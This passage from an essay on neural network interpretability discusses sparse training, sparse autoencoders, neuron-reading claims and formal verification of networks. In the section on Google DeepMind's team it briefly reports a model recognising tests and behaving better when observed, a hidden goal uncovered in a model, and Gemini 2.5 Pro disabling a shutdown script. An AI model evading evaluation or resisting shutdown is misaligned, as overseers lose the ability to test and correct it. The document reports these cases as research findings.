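P1 may seem to exaggerate the machine's role, because people choose the network's layout, error measure and training examples, all of which affect the weights. For example, Pomerleau's altered training images shrank the large weights in the corners.

But such choices do not determine individual weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that developers almost never understand the mechanisms behind what a network has learned. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 are better evidence. People gave them all the same layout, error measure and photographs, yet the networks came out different, so those choices cannot have determined the weights. Pomerleau also aimed at a region of the image and left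 the values to training.

P1 is false of some untrained networks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) mentions a tool called Tracr, which translates a program written by a person into the weights of a network. P1 holds for trained networks. The objection is more useful against P2, because if people's choices affect the weights as a group, people might be able to choose a kind of training that produces legible weights.

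### Training a network to be legible

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the number of connections in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, removing those connections. They tightened the limit as training went on, and in the sparsest networks about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Having few connections per neuron makes it harder for training to spread a computation across many neurons.

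The researchers trained these networks on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

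One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The circuit for it has nine connections and follows steps that a programmer might well have written. One neuron detects either kind of quotation mark, and another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative one for a single. A later part of the network finds the detected mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

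Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the network to close an inner list wrongly. The network did make this mistake, as did ordinary networks of similar ability. This is the kind of understanding Beisbart asks for, since the researchers could predict how a change in the input would change the result.

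No person intended these weights either, so P1 is as true of these networks as of any others, but P2 is less true of them. Katz's claim that networks are opaque because computers generate them is therefore incomplete. Their opacity also depends on what the computer optimises and under what limits.

Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits by hand, though, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The search for small circuits can also mislead. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, but then tried the search on a nonsense task in which the network had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when". The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 parts for a sensible task with pronouns. In another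 test, many of the circuits it found failed completely on a type of sentence that the full network got right 81% of the time, so they can't be how the network did it. Drori attributes these problems to the search method, not the sparse training.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the search by testing weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule counted only if it also worked on fresh text. By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' network and 9.6% in another sparse network were reliably interpretable, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks. Sparse training made a large difference, but most of the remaining weights still had no short rule that worked on fresh text.

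Gao and colleagues also estimate that their networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of comparable ability, both to train and to run. They do not expect such networks ever to match the most capable models, and they had difficulty keeping the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists the same two problems.

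Limiting how many neurons are active, instead of how many connections a network has, may have smaller drawbacks. An attempt in 2022 modified the function in each neuron to make more neurons respond to a single concept, but this could hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. They took a sample of neurons and had a language model describe each one based on the passages that activated it most, then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary network that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. However, the sparse network needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one. It also had only five layers and was trained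 on simple children's stories, and nobody has shown that the method works at the size of a commercial chatbot.

Such increases in computing are more practical for small control networks. ALVINN trained in about four minutes, so training that took a thousand times as long would still finish in less than three days. But the factor of a thousand comes from language models and may not carry over to steering, and a network that takes far more computing to run must still turn the wheel in time.

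## How much of a network people can read today

Training a network to be legible is expensive, so P2 depends mostly on how well people can read ordinary networks. For years the usual view was that people could hardly read them at all, and Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* gives this difficulty as a reason it is hard to "certify that a model is truly safe".

In autumn 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of networks, reported that they could describe most neurons in large language models in a few words. Critics replied that people still understand almost nothing about how the best models work. How both could be true depends on what researchers do when they read a neuron.

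### Four steps for reading a neuron

Researchers run a large amount of text through the network and record when a neuron is most active. A person or a language model then looks at the passages that activated it most and writes a short description, such as "mentions of the Titanic". Next, someone who has only the description predicts whether the neuron will be active on new text. Finally, the researchers switch the neuron off, usually by setting its output to zero, and see how the network's answers change.

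Researchers need the prediction because people readily see patterns in a dozen passages, and some of those patterns won't hold in the next dozen. They also need to switch the neuron off, because it could respond to every mention of the Titanic without any later part of the network using its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes both requirements in its definition of the field: explanations must be falsifiable and must be about causes inside the model.

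Descriptions of neurons can still be wrong if the tools are too narrow. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have several unrelated functions. Closer inspection showed that the neuron was often active because the next word was going to be "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding words.

### Sparse autoencoders

After 2022, much of the field stopped reading neurons directly. If the superposition hypothesis is right, each feature lies along a direction shared by many neurons, and researchers have to find these directions before they can describe the features. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent the first network's internal activity using only a few active features at a time.

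The researchers save the activity of one layer, a list of numbers, for each word in a large body of text. The sparse autoencoder takes one such list as input and is trained to reproduce it. Its hidden layer usually has many more neurons than the list has numbers. Training lowers the sum of two terms: the squared difference between the output and the original list, and a penalty that grows with the total activity of the hidden neurons. The penalty keeps most hidden neurons at zero for any given word. The researchers treat each hidden neuron as a candidate feature and read it using the four steps above.

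The colour network from the previous section stores three colours as arrows in two numbers. Suppose a sparse autoencoder for this network has three hidden neurons, each of which measures how well the stored pair matches one of the arrows and then applies ReLU. If only red is present, the stored pair is (1, 0), the hidden neurons give 1, 0 and 0, and the autoencoder correctly outputs (1, 0). The first hidden neuron is active for red and for no other single colour.

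If red and green are both present, the stored pair is (0.5, 0.87) and the hidden neurons give 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The output is half the red arrow plus half the green one, or (0.25, 0.43). The active neurons match the colours present, but the output reproduces only half of the stored activity.

A larger sparse autoencoder can remove this error, but it does so by treating mixtures of colours as separate features. The pair (0.5, 0.87) is an arrow of length 1, halfway between red and green. With six hidden neurons, three for the colours and three for the mixtures of two, the sparse autoencoder can reproduce each colour and each mixture exactly with only one neuron active. Each neuron subtracts 0.5 from its match and doubles the result, so it stays at zero for the neighbouring arrows. This solution also has a lower penalty, because reproducing red and green together exactly takes one neuron at strength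 1 instead of two. Someone who read off the features would list six, though the network's designer put in three. What researchers find with a sparse autoencoder therefore depends partly on how large they make it.

### Why Google DeepMind's team lost interest

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and described the results at the end of 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had measured progress by how accurately a sparse autoencoder could rebuild a network's activity with a given number of active features. That score improved, but nobody could say what the remaining error meant or how small it had to be.

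The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a detector built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary detector, but this was mostly false. Researchers got similarly poor results when they tried to use the features to make a model forget something.

Sparse autoencoders also disappointed in tests of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's standard tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than the simpler method, although many researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions.

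Sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can score about as well on some common measures as those trained on real networks. This is another reason to be cautious about scores.

Sparse autoencoders did help researchers find things that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers used them to discover signals for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model, and to find that a model was planning ahead. The team thinks that people who already know what they want to study do better to collect examples of it instead.

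The team also stopped aiming for a complete account of how a network works, though it did not rule out that others might achieve one. It had found that it could answer some of its questions without one. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the change of direction, Nanda (2025) recommended choosing tasks with a measurable result that bears on safety.

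Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had once hoped for much more. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". A forum post, *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, quotes him as seeing no realistic prospect of people understanding enough of a model's messy details to give the robust guarantees that some want. If he is right, an authority cannot expect to certify a large language model by reading it.

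### Cats, cars and V shapes

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which helped persuade many researchers, including Cammarata, that networks pack unrelated things together. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports Cammarata's new explanation that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. This is a better description than "cats and cars" because it predicts that other objects with the same V shape should also activate the neuron.

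The essay also disputes a second classic example. Cammarata and Chris Olah, another pioneer of the field, once found a signal for cars that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published example of the right kind.

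Researchers had originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. According to the essay, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easily interpretable with the improved layout, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several for specific kinds, but these neurons did not mix unrelated things.

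This is good evidence against superposition in that network, since a shortage of neurons should cause unrelated things to share them. But the 99% applies to one layer of one modified network, and "easily interpretable" is a judgement about what each neuron responds to. Evidence from AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, is less favourable. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's single neurons with its principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activity varies most. Explanations based on neurons reflected the network's function less fully and were harder to understand. The two results may be compatible, because AlexNet predates the changes in layout that Cammarata credits with making neurons legible.

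Cammarata's figures for language models are more tentative. In many recent models, a neuron passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

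For comparison, the essay cites two figures from 2023. Researchers at Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a simple measure of progress, since the models, tools and scoring all changed in between.

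The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains many apparent mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related meanings during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who knew this history might count one job, even if the finished neuron looked polysemantic. The share of neurons with one job also falls if the audit includes weak activity. The Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the exact figure matters less than why things share a neuron, and included a rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

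### Tests on larger language models

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights. The neurons in each layer of such a model are divided into groups called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token (a word or piece of a word).

To test how many neurons matter at any one time, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in each token's chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. If this is right, a person explaining one step of the calculation can ignore most of the neurons.

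They then traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, and sorted its strong activations into "modes", or distinct roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, such as one that deals with Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Automated research agents wrote descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, token by token. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This suggests that the descriptions did more than summarise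 the collected examples, because a summary would be unlikely to lead to stronger ones.

The 95% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Even a description as loose as "places in the American West" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text. And when strong activation is rare, most of the passages flagged by an accurate predictor can still be wrong. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are right 95% of the time for both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 passages, they would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 of the rest, so fewer than 2% of the flags would be right.

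The sparsity result has also been challenged. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the result comes from a single model and that Goodfire's count left out an always-on expert in each layer. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. If the neurons to keep are selected from all the active ones, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

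The same study applied that limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. In each of the four families of ordinary models, without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
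| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The number matters more than the share to someone who has to read the neurons. At one minute per neuron, reading 286,000 neurons for a single token would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Automated agents can do much of this reading, but then people have to trust the agents' descriptions.

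The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two other mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. Whether this holds for Goodfire's model is unknown.

### What a neuron adds

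A neuron that responds to several unrelated things may still have only one effect on a model's output. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, therefore looked at what neurons contribute to that output. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by how active the neuron is, to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers use as input. To put the list into words, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool related to work on finding the concepts that a model is ready to express at a given moment (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

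One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B pushes the model toward "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the Gospel of John. Judged only by its inputs, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated things. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron is active, did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that what a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, so a reader does not have to learn a new code for each layer. Both results count against P2 as people usually understood it before 2026. However, the John neuron is another case where the count depends on what a person chooses to count. It adds a single word, but someone interested in facts may prefer to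 say that it helps with two facts.

### How 99% and 0.01% can both be right

*Media Monitor* reports three sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

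Potts's first complaint is somewhat weaker than it was in October, because Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap, have since published measurements. Outside checks such as inneratom-ai's are still important, partly because Goodfire is building a business. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

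Hilton's and Cammarata's figures are percentages of different things, so they need not conflict. Cammarata's is the share of neurons that have a short description, while Hilton's is the share of the model's workings that people can explain. Describing every neuron would not be enough to determine Hilton's figure.

The six-weight network, which computes the distance between two inputs, illustrates the difference. If we change its last weight from 1 to −1, the output becomes ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), which equals x1 − x2 and is negative whenever x2 is larger. For inputs of 0.2 and 0.8, the original network gives 0.6 and the changed one gives −0.6. Both networks have the same hidden neurons, described as "how far the first input exceeds the second" and "how far the second exceeds the first". Someone with a perfect description of every hidden neuron could not tell from those descriptions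 which network they had.

With two hidden neurons, the remaining step is to look at two weights, but in a large model it is to work out how hundreds of thousands of active neurons combine over dozens of layers. In an informal note, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its neurons or feature directions to the program's variables. A programmer who knows what each variable holds has made a good start on understanding an unfamiliar program, but still has to find out what the program does with them.

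ARC's standard for an explanation is stricter still, and its own researchers could not meet it for a network of 432 weights. By that standard, Hilton's figure of 0.01% may be too high for a model with a trillion weights. But researchers have no agreed unit for measuring a network's "inner workings", so the figure is better read as a judgement of how far the field has to go than as a measurement.

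According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts part of the criticism, saying that some people have taken the claims too far, that the findings are not a full solution, and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. So the two sides disagree less about what is known now than about what follows from it. If neurons are good units, researchers can begin tracing how they combine without first training a second network to find the units, and the remaining work may go quickly. inneratom-ai credits researchers at the lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful to what the model does. Critics can reply that tracing the combinations was always the hard part.

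P2 therefore needs to be split into two claims. "Trained weights do not come in units people can read" now looks too strong for many networks if reading a unit means describing what it responds to or adds. The premise still holds for every large model if reading means using the units to work out why the network made a decision and what it would do otherwise.

### What a certifier or repairer would need

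An authority might accept readings of neurons as evidence if they were complete, meaning that nothing they left out could have an important effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues come closest with their 2.9%, but that is an average over a body of text, and a small average can hide a large change in a few cases. Steering by the grass caused Pomerleau's network almost no error until it reached a bridge. A Colorado neuron's rare tornado mode could matter more to a certifier than its common one.

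A complete account of a network must also cover the parts that are not neurons. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention moves information from one word to another, and the residual stream carries it from layer to layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that neurons don't store extra features in overlapping directions, because the interference would be too great, but expects that the residual stream does. If so, a person could read every neuron and still have trouble reading the information passed between them. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will need different methods for neurons, attention and the residual stream.

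The descriptions would also need a known error rate on the kinds of input that matter. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, and would like to see the methods tested on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to get round its safety training. The passages that Goodfire's agents wrote do not establish the error rate, because an agent that looks for text matching a description can confirm that the neuron responds to it, but is unlikely to find text that activates the neuron for some other reason.

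testingthewaters also proposes a simple test of whether a reading is worth having: does it predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does? Simpler tools are a fair comparison too. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Small error rates add up when a decision depends on many neurons. If an explanation relies on 100 descriptions, each with a 97% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 5%. Some of the errors may not affect the decision, but an engineer would have to know which ones.

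Tests on single neurons cannot show how the parts of a network interact. Suppose a network brakes if either of two neurons is active, and both respond to pedestrians. Switching off either one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the brake, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Shone and Dunlap's results on facts suggest that real models have backups of this kind.

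One neuron can also serve several purposes, so changing it to repair one behavior can damage another. If a model gave wrong answers about John the Ripper, an engineer might trace them to the neuron that adds "John" and weaken it. Even if the description of that neuron were accurate, weakening it could make the model worse at naming John as the author of the fourth Gospel.

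## Proving facts about a network without reading it

An engineer with an accurate description of every neuron would still not know everything that a change might affect. A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs, and a computer can sometimes produce one from the weights alone, without anyone knowing what any neuron is for. According to P3, certifying, modifying, extending and reasoning about a system all depend on people reading its parts. Reasoning is the easiest of the four to do without reading them.

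In formal verification, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the network meets the condition for every input in the set (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, *When to Trust AI*, 2023). A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict instead of returning "unknown".

### A proof about six weights

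The six-weight network computes the distance between two numbers from 0 to 1:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

Suppose an engineer must show that y never exceeds 1. Testing every case is impractical even here, because each input can take about a billion values in the rounded numbers that computers commonly use, which makes about a billion billion pairs.

The simplest kind of proof calculates a range for each neuron separately. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's result lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron has the same range, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle the question, because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require each input to be larger than the other.

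Splitting the problem into two cases removes the impossible combination:

- If x1 is at least as large as x2, the second neuron gives 0 and y = x1 − x2. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least 0, y is at most 1.
- If x2 is larger, the first neuron gives 0 and y = x2 − x1, which is at most 1 for the same reason.

Every pair of inputs falls into one of the cases, so the property holds. The proof does not use the fact that the network measures a distance, and a computer could carry it out even if nobody had recorded the network's purpose.

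Checking cases becomes harder as a network grows because the number of cases can increase exponentially. Each ReLU neuron either passes its sum on or returns 0, so two neurons have up to four combinations and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ. Two cases were enough here because the neurons are never both positive. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

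### Reluplex and collision avoidance

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 neurons. Katz, who later wrote the 2020 paper on opacity, and his colleagues already considered large networks "incomprehensible to humans" and concluded that a computer would have to do the reasoning.

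The networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They were exploring 45 networks that needed less than three megabytes in total. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong left and right turns, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad answer for an input that was not tested.

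Reluplex looks for an input that violates the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It starts with values for all the neurons that may be inconsistent with one another and corrects them one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases, input above zero and input below zero, only after correcting that neuron five times. After it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the rest often needed no splitting, because the earlier choices forced their inputs to one side of zero.

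These are some of the properties that Katz and colleagues checked:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 4.6 days |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
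| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | not given |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | 11.1 hours |

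The counterexample confirmed that the network disagreed with the original table, which engineers had also seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. The proofs could also be wrong, because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic. The team took steps to limit the errors but could not guarantee that the program was sound.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, here by running the network on a proposed counterexample. But nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

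Their proof turns a famous hard puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of demands, such as "A or B or C must be true", and the question is whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can test a demand:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This is 1 if at least one of the three is true, and 0 if none is. Where a demand contains "not C", the network uses 1 − c. For a list of ten demands, the results add up to 10 only if all ten hold. So a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network's output can reach 10 could also solve the puzzle quickly. A few extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

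NP-completeness concerns the hardest possible networks, and trained ones may be much easier to verify. On the ACAS Xu networks, the nested splits went about 20 to 70 deep, far short of 300.

### Straight lines and fewer splits

The best current verifiers rely on tighter bounds, so they need less splitting. The separate ranges for the six-weight network were too loose because they left out how each neuron depends on the inputs. Linear bound propagation keeps this information by placing a straight line above each ReLU.

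If z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The two are equal at z = −1 and z = 1, and (z + 1)/2 is larger in between. The first neuron is therefore at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and the second is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. When we add these bounds, the inputs cancel and leave 1, which proves the property without splitting the problem into cases.

Straight-line bounds alone can't prove some properties. The sum y + x1 + x2 never exceeds 2, because it is always twice the larger input. But the straight-line bound on y is 1, which only limits the sum to 3. To prove the limit of 2, the verifier has to split a neuron into its two cases and compute new bounds for each. If x1 is at least as large as x2, the sum is 2 × x1, which is at most 2, and the other case is similar. Verifiers repeat this step, called branching, until they prove the property in every case, find a counterexample or run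 out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 verifiers. The best ones combined bound propagation with branching on graphics processors. Three verifiers answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Reluplex had needed hours for some of the same questions and left others unanswered, though on older hardware.

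The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Almost a third of those came from one set about networks with some 4,000 weights, so the separate results are more informative:

| Subject | Weights per network | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
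| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| A large image network, VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

Whether a proof is feasible depends on more than the network's size. The vision transformers were the hardest networks in this table, although they have about a two-thousandth as many weights as VGG16. This is partly because attention involves more complicated functions than ReLU, but the questions also differed. Some of the VGG16 questions let only one pixel change, which probably leaves most neurons on the same side of zero. The transformer questions let every pixel value change by 1/255 of its range. The team behind α,β-CROWN set these questions and had already removed any that a simpler method could answer.

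These image questions are all about robustness, meaning that small changes to one input do not change the network's answer. A wrong answer can be as robust as a right one, so proving robustness does not show that the answer is correct. The two transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but, as with training them to be easier to read, there is a trade-off. Ladner and colleagues describe an image network trained this way that classified 83.5% of test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was right and would stay right if every pixel changed by up to 2/255. When engineers trained a network of the same design to withstand changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

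### Who checks the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program too and may contain mistakes. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one answer that the judges marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed verifier gave 94.

Such errors can be hard to detect. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, compared with the winner's 123. But the people who set these questions had tried to exclude any that had a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. They warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other sets, so its perfect score on this one is weak evidence that its proofs are sound.

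Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so very close to a boundary it might do something the proof rules out. The organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

Researchers are much further from proving facts about language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, to test whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text could alter the next word. For one size of change, it reports success on 20 of 50 samples. Even these results are not strict proofs, because the method doubles an estimated error as a safety margin, and the evidence that doubling is enough comes from random tests. The best current models are thousands of times larger, and their users care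 about whole conversations rather than single words.

### What it costs to explain a decision

Verification shows that a network will behave in a certain way, but people affected by a decision usually want to know why the network made it. Computers can answer some precise versions of that question, and mathematicians can measure how much computation this requires.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, did this for three kinds of model that give a yes or no based on yes-or-no inputs. One was a linear model and another was a multilayer network with ReLU. The third was a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that branches can rejoin. In the table, "quick" means that the work grows only moderately as the model gets larger:

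| Question about a decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse it? | quick | quick | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs guarantee it, whatever the others are? | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | quick | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
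| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes? | #P-complete | quick | #P-complete |

Problems that are coNP-complete are about as hard as NP-complete ones, but they are questions where a counterexample would prove that the answer is no. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both, and that #P-complete problems are harder still.

Finding the fewest inputs that must change to reverse a decision is easier for a linear model than for a network. Suppose a linear model approves a loan if an applicant's score is at least 10, and an applicant has 6. Each input adds a fixed amount to the score, so a computer can take the largest increases first until the score reaches 10. If the best change adds 3 and the next adds 2, the applicant needs two changes. In a network, the effect of one change depends on the others, and two changes that have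 no effect separately may reverse the decision together. With 100 inputs, there are about 79 million ways to choose up to five to change, and no known method always avoids searching through combinations like these.

This supports the common belief that networks are harder to explain than linear models or trees, but only for these questions. The count in the last row is as hard to compute for a linear model as for a network. Barceló and colleagues also found that one kind of question becomes harder as networks get deeper. They do not claim that their definition of interpretability, which is based on computing time, is the right one, since most definitions concern people.

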